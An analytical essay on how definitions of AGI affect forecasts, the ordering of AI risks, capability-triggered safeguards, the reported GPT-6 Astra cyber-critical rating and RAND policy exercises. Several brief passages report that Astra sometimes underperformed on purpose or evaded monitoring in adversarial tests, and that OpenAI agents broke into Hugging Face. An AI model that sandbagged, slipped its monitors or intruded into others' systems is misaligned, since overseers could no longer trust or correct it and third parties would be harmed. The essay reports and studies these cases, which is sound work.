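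The three stages explain why some forecasts differ, but Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for only some of the disagreement. Their best example is the unusually clear-cut question of whether AI will, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. Hardly any of that difference can come from the meaning of "solve". If OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, the second group was far too pessimistic.

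The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similarly precise question about eight-hour software tasks. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

The direction of change is more consistent than the dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. Metaculus's dates also moved earlier, over a longer period. The wording of HLMI and FAOL stayed the same, so a change in definition can't explain these shifts. Forecasters were responding to what AI could do, or to each other.

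Forecasters may not have responded enough to recent AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he writes that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. He includes himself among those who expected too little.

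Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* comes close to the opposite conclusion because it looks at different tasks. Benchmarks such as METR's favour work that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. Using data from inside OpenAI, Naam finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would imply. Both men could be right, since AI could beat most forecasts on benchmarks without making equal progress in ordinary work.

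More evidence from inside the companies would help separate these explanations. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones notes that they measured this pace by scores on well-specified tests, the kind of evidence Naam distrusts, and that Anthropic redacted the most important data. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's figures because the company hasn't published any as detailed as OpenAI's.

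## How the definition changes the order of risks

People who worry about advanced AI often describe its dangers as a sequence. Narrow AI comes first, then AGI, which improves itself until it becomes superintelligence. The gravest dangers, including human extinction, come at that last stage. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical version of this sequence and reports that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow AI, along with Siri and Alexa.

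In this sequence, AGI is a warning that the worst dangers are close. Someone who accepts the sequence and thinks AGI is some way off will naturally conclude that the worst dangers are even further off. Whether that conclusion is safe depends on what they mean by "AGI".

### What the sequence assumes

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for the middle of the sequence. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

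His argument starts from a machine that is superhuman at everything, but many definitions of AGI require much less. Most well-educated adults couldn't design a better language model, so a system that only matched them on the tasks chosen by Hendrycks and colleagues might not be able to either.

One could reply that educated adults can train as AI researchers. If a system learned as well as they do, a company could train it the same way and run thousands of copies. The argument that AGI leads to self-improvement would then hold, but only under definitions that require the ability to learn, and the training would take time.

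The sequence is also based on the assumption that self-improvement requires AGI. But a system could be excellent at AI research and mediocre at much else. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people might build AGI while still far from recursive self-improvement, "or vice versa". Others define AGI as a system that automates all or nearly all of AI research, which makes AGI and self-improvement the same step. Sarma and colleagues include this definition in their list.

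It is also uncertain how quickly self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Tom Davidson in which even partial automation of AI research speeds up the work needed to automate the rest. Under a wide range of assumptions, AI might go from helping researchers slightly to replacing them within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more obstacles. Some abilities may require data that can only come from slow interaction with the real world, computing power costs money, and researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems for self-improvement. Such systems would have to monitor AI research itself, because a declaration of AGI might come too early or too late.

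Some people now leave AGI out of the sequence. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports a November post by Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Other mathematicians were still checking the proof. Wang argued that models will be intelligent enough to automate AI research, which demands much less intellectually than the Riemann hypothesis, and to become superhuman at improving themselves. He went straight from mathematics to superintelligence. One weakness in the argument is that research takes more than intelligence, and Wang himself listed experimentation and specialised know-how among the things models still lack. But whether he is right doesn't depend on when, or whether, anyone calls a model AGI.

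### One set of events, four definitions

In the following example, everyone agrees about the future of AI. All the dates except the first are invented. AI becomes capable of serious cyberattacks in 2026 and of giving real help with biological weapons in 2027. It automates AI research in 2029 and becomes superintelligent in 2033. Businesses take time to adopt it, so widespread job loss comes in 2035.

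The same people define AGI in four ways, and in the future they agree on, AI meets each definition in a different year. It automates AI research in 2029, matches a well-educated adult in every cognitive domain in 2031, and outperforms people at most economically valuable work in 2032. It becomes transformative AI in 2035, after bringing about a transition as large as the industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues list transformative AI among the definitions of AGI, although many writers distinguish the two terms.

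| Event | AGI automates AI research (2029) | AGI matches an educated adult (2031) | AGI does most valuable work (2032) | AGI is transformative AI (2035) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cyber capability (2026) | Before AGI | Before AGI | Before AGI | Before AGI |
| Help with biological weapons (2027) | Before AGI | Before AGI | Before AGI | Before AGI |
| Automated AI research (2029) | At AGI | Before AGI | Before AGI | Before AGI |
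| Superintelligence (2033) | After AGI | After AGI | After AGI | Before AGI |
| Wide job loss (2035) | After AGI | After AGI | After AGI | At AGI |

Changing the definition changes which event in the sequence is called "AGI", but not when any event happens. With the first definition, people would say that AGI started the self-improvement that led to superintelligence. With the last, transformative AI, they would say that superintelligence came two years before AGI. This odd-sounding order is possible because transformative AI is defined by its outcomes, which take time.

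The label matters in practice if someone uses it to decide when to act. For example, a government might plan to introduce safeguards on the day AGI arrives.

| Definition of AGI | Safeguards begin | Delay after serious cyber capability | Time left before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automates AI research | 2029 | 3 years | 4 years |
| Matches an educated adult | 2031 | 5 years | 2 years |
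| Does most valuable work | 2032 | 6 years | 1 year |
| Transformative AI | 2035 | 9 years | None; 2 years late |

Under all four definitions, the safeguards come too late for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under one, they are also too late for superintelligence.

Some entries in the first table follow from the definitions, so a different forecast would not change them. If AGI means AI that automates AI research, then AGI and automated AI research must arrive together. Superintelligence could hardly come before AI that matches an educated adult, because a system far better than the best people in nearly every field would also match ordinary educated people in those fields.

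The other entries depend on the dates. Well-educated adults can't usually break into a well-protected computer system or make a biological weapon, so a system could match them in every domain without being able to do either. If AI had developed differently, both dangers might have come after AGI.

Wide job loss is the hardest event to place in the order. O'Neill and colleagues report that many economists expect AI to create new jobs as it displaces old ones, as earlier technologies did, while many AI researchers think AGI could replace workers rapidly. If the economists are right, wide job loss might never happen, even after AGI. It could also happen before AGI, if separate systems, none of them AGI, replaced drivers, bookkeepers and call-centre staff. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) already lists labour displacement among the harms people can observe.

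Someone who expected wide job loss in 2028 and automated AI research in 2040 would disagree with the example about the events themselves, and changing the definition of AGI could not resolve that. Two people who argue about whether a danger will come before or after AGI could each list the events in the order they expect them, without using the term. If their lists match, they disagree only about what counts as AGI.

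### The record on cyber capability

Sarma and colleagues write that "Dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition", and that a system short of general intelligence could still pose significant risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. GPT-6 Astra is a test of this claim for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It has a High level for cybersecurity and a more serious Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement.

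Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave this evidence as one of two reasons to strengthen the company's monitoring and containment of models throughout training. The other was that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, an incident that did not involve Astra, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*.

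By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded after more tests that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. Business Standard reports that in testing Astra found and used two such flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's browser.

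Two days later, the company released Astra to the public with the stronger protections described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), but kept Astra's most powerful cyber tools for a limited group. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the protections might misclassify users' legitimate work as misuse and interrupt it, even when it has nothing to do with security.

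People still disagreed about whether Astra was AGI, but that didn't affect the safeguards, which depended on what the model could do to other people's computers. Depending on whether they count Astra as AGI, people can say that the serious cyber capability arrived with AGI or before it, without changing their view of how dangerous the model is.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) uses the common sequence to argue that people should become more sceptical of an existential catastrophe in the near future, because after 60 years nobody has observed recursive self-improvement or AI that strategically works against its makers. Their absence is some evidence, though the paper accepts that data up to 2025 can't rule out a later acceleration. But Astra reached the Critical level less than a year later, and OpenAI's threshold requires neither development. The argument may still hold for human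 extinction, which is its subject, but it gives no reason to expect that serious dangers short of extinction are also far off.

### Capability triggers

OpenAI's framework is a capability trigger, a rule that requires a developer to add safeguards when a model has a particular dangerous ability. Sarma and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have such frameworks. The developer names the ability in advance, tests each new model for it and decides what protection each level requires.

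One of these triggers matches a definition of AGI. The 2023 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that Sarma and colleagues cite listed autonomous AI research as an ability that calls for stronger safety measures. Someone who defines AGI by the automation of AI research could therefore say that Anthropic had an AGI trigger, but the policy works just as well for people who define AGI differently.

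Developers can also act on capability triggers before the evidence is complete. OpenAI began to tighten its controls when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, more than three weeks before it confirmed this. Under its 2025 agreement with Microsoft, by contrast, some terms would change only after a panel had verified AGI. Waiting for confirmation can make sense before stopping a payment, but it makes much less sense before securing a model that might be able to break into other companies' systems.

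A list of triggers also has weaknesses. Phrases such as "many well-protected systems" still require judgement, and OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decided whether its own model met it. The company therefore has much the same conflict of interest as when its board had the power to declare AGI, though an outsider could check a claim about software flaws more easily than a claim about general intelligence. The list also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. A very general system might be dangerous in some other way, which is a reason to pay some attention to generality itself.

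A single AGI date would be a poor guide to when to act, because the best time varies with the danger. Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security measures follow what systems can do, since a dangerous ability can matter before many people have access to it. Policies on jobs and education can follow measured economic effects, which usually leave more time to adjust.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

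A series of exercises at RAND, the American research organisation, suggests that the word "AGI" still influences what people advise, even if capabilities make better triggers.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the US president during an imaginary crisis. In the first turn, they heard that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, they learned that a leading American company wanted government support because its system had crossed a performance threshold that the company claimed was AGI.

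The participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. People who took AGI to mean a system as capable as an educated office worker would have had less reason to hurry than people who took it to mean one that could rapidly improve itself.

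Participants' advice also depended on which risks worried them most, so people using the same definition could still disagree. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to favour speeding up American work or countering China's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

These were discussions rather than controlled experiments, so they can't show how much of the advice came from the definition. Some participants may have decided what they wanted to do and then pictured an AGI that justified it. To test the definition's effect, RAND could repeat the second turn, giving half the groups only the word "AGI" and telling the other half exactly what the company's system could do. If the groups told what the system could do agreed more closely, the word had probably caused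 some of the disagreement.

The participants saw part of the problem, which was that they had to judge whether two technical claims were true, the 12-month deadline implied by China's programme and the American company's announcement. They wanted the government to have enough of its own expertise to assess such claims quickly.

### Future dangers and present harms

Critics often complain that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks.

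The definition of AGI could affect the order of risks through the way institutions divide their work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI safety dealt only with catastrophes from future systems. Funders would rank projects by how much they reduced the risk of those catastrophes, so work on present harms would fall down the list. Governments wouldn't consult the people who knew most about present harms. Developers could talk a great deal about safety while resisting regulation that would affect them now.

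If AGI were in the future by definition, and AI safety meant the study of risks from AGI, the field would exclude every harm once it had happened. A fixed threshold would reduce this problem, because the field would then cover present harms from any system that met the threshold. But it would still exclude harms from systems below the threshold, including everything that the tables above place before AGI.

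Whether talk of existential risk actually distracts people from present harms is a separate question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the complaint as a chain of causes, each of which needs evidence. For example, such talk would have to increase the hype and investment around AI, and the extra hype would have to take attention away from present harms. The paper adds that many people who worry about extinction also worry about present risks, and that their arguments can strengthen the case for oversight now.

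In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on individual readers. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read nothing as a control. Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than existential risks throughout.

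One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

The experiments measured opinions after a few headlines, so they can't show the effects of years of such coverage, or how funders and governments behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, citing Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the promise of AGI makes regulation seem obsolete and private companies seem the rightful guardians of humanity's future. A minister could be as worried about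 bias as ever and still spend the whole budget on preparing for AGI. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to track spending and legislation.

### A poor milestone?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would not be a sensible milestone even if everyone agreed on a definition. They compare it with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and its effects were immediate. They think AGI lacks both features, because no one level of ability clearly matters most and new technologies take decades to spread through an economy. They conclude that a company's declaration that it has built AGI has no implications for businesses, governments or safety.

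Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about safety on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people give it. Power is its ability to change its surroundings, and it depends on the access and authority people allow the system. A model that can write excellent legal letters has little power if a lawyer has to approve each one, and much more if it can send them and settle cases itself. Since people decide how much power to grant, Narayanan and Kapoor see no level of capability at which humanity must lose control.

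The distinction is useful, but capability can make power harder to limit. Business Standard reports that Astra compresses its own reasoning, which leaves less for a person or an automatic checker to read. In adversarial tests it could sometimes perform badly on purpose or evade monitoring without being caught, although it broke its safety rules less often than its predecessor. A company that tries to supervise such a model closely may therefore do so less well than it intends.

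Astra's cyber rating is consistent with their view of AGI, because OpenAI acted on a specific capability rather than a declaration of AGI. But it counts against any suggestion that thresholds in general are useless. Their request for early warning of self-improvement also needs a threshold, because somebody has to decide how much automated research should trigger a warning.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Another, particularly relevant to safety, is "generality debt". Developers who promise that a system will do anything can put off deciding what it is for, and the postponed work becomes harder later. An engineer can test a bridge for the loads it will carry, but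 it is hard to test a system for its normal conditions of use if its makers say it will work in any environment.

They recommend more specific and more varied goals, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the people AI affects. They also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They admit they can't rule out that somebody will manage this, but they doubt it would be enough. People like AGI as a goal partly because it offers one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. And words such as "intelligence" and "general" suggest benefits for everyone, however carefully a researcher defines them.

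This is a good argument against organising a field around AGI, but a weaker one against using AGI as a warning. Researchers might decide that AGI is a foolish goal for most of them and still want to know the level of capability at which they will need new precautions.

### Preparing in time

The best reason to keep a named threshold is that it gets people to prepare before they are certain. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. When the RAND study appeared, some forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. If they are right, a government that waits for a settled definition will have very little time to prepare.

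The word also brings together people who might not attend a meeting about twenty separate capabilities. Girven, who works on the RAND exercises, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios within a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. Since each run lasts two hours, that implies an average of at least 13 players per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

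Although the series has "AGI" in its title, much of the preparation doesn't depend on AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) uses a scenario about AI and biological threats, and proposes better outbreak surveillance and closer monitoring of how dangerous technology spreads, among other measures. A government could use either of these against a system that nobody considers AGI, or against an ordinary epidemic. Similarly, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes.

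At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), members of Congress and security experts also broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous AI could pose serious risks, even though the timing is uncertain and people dispute what "AGI" means. They did not think the risks depended on a single technological milestone.

"AGI" can therefore be a useful name for what people are planning for, while the plans themselves refer to things they can observe. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make governments reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far away. One is AI completing several-week software projects without human help. The other is AI automating more than half of AI research. Officials could look for both without agreeing on whether either would amount to AGI.
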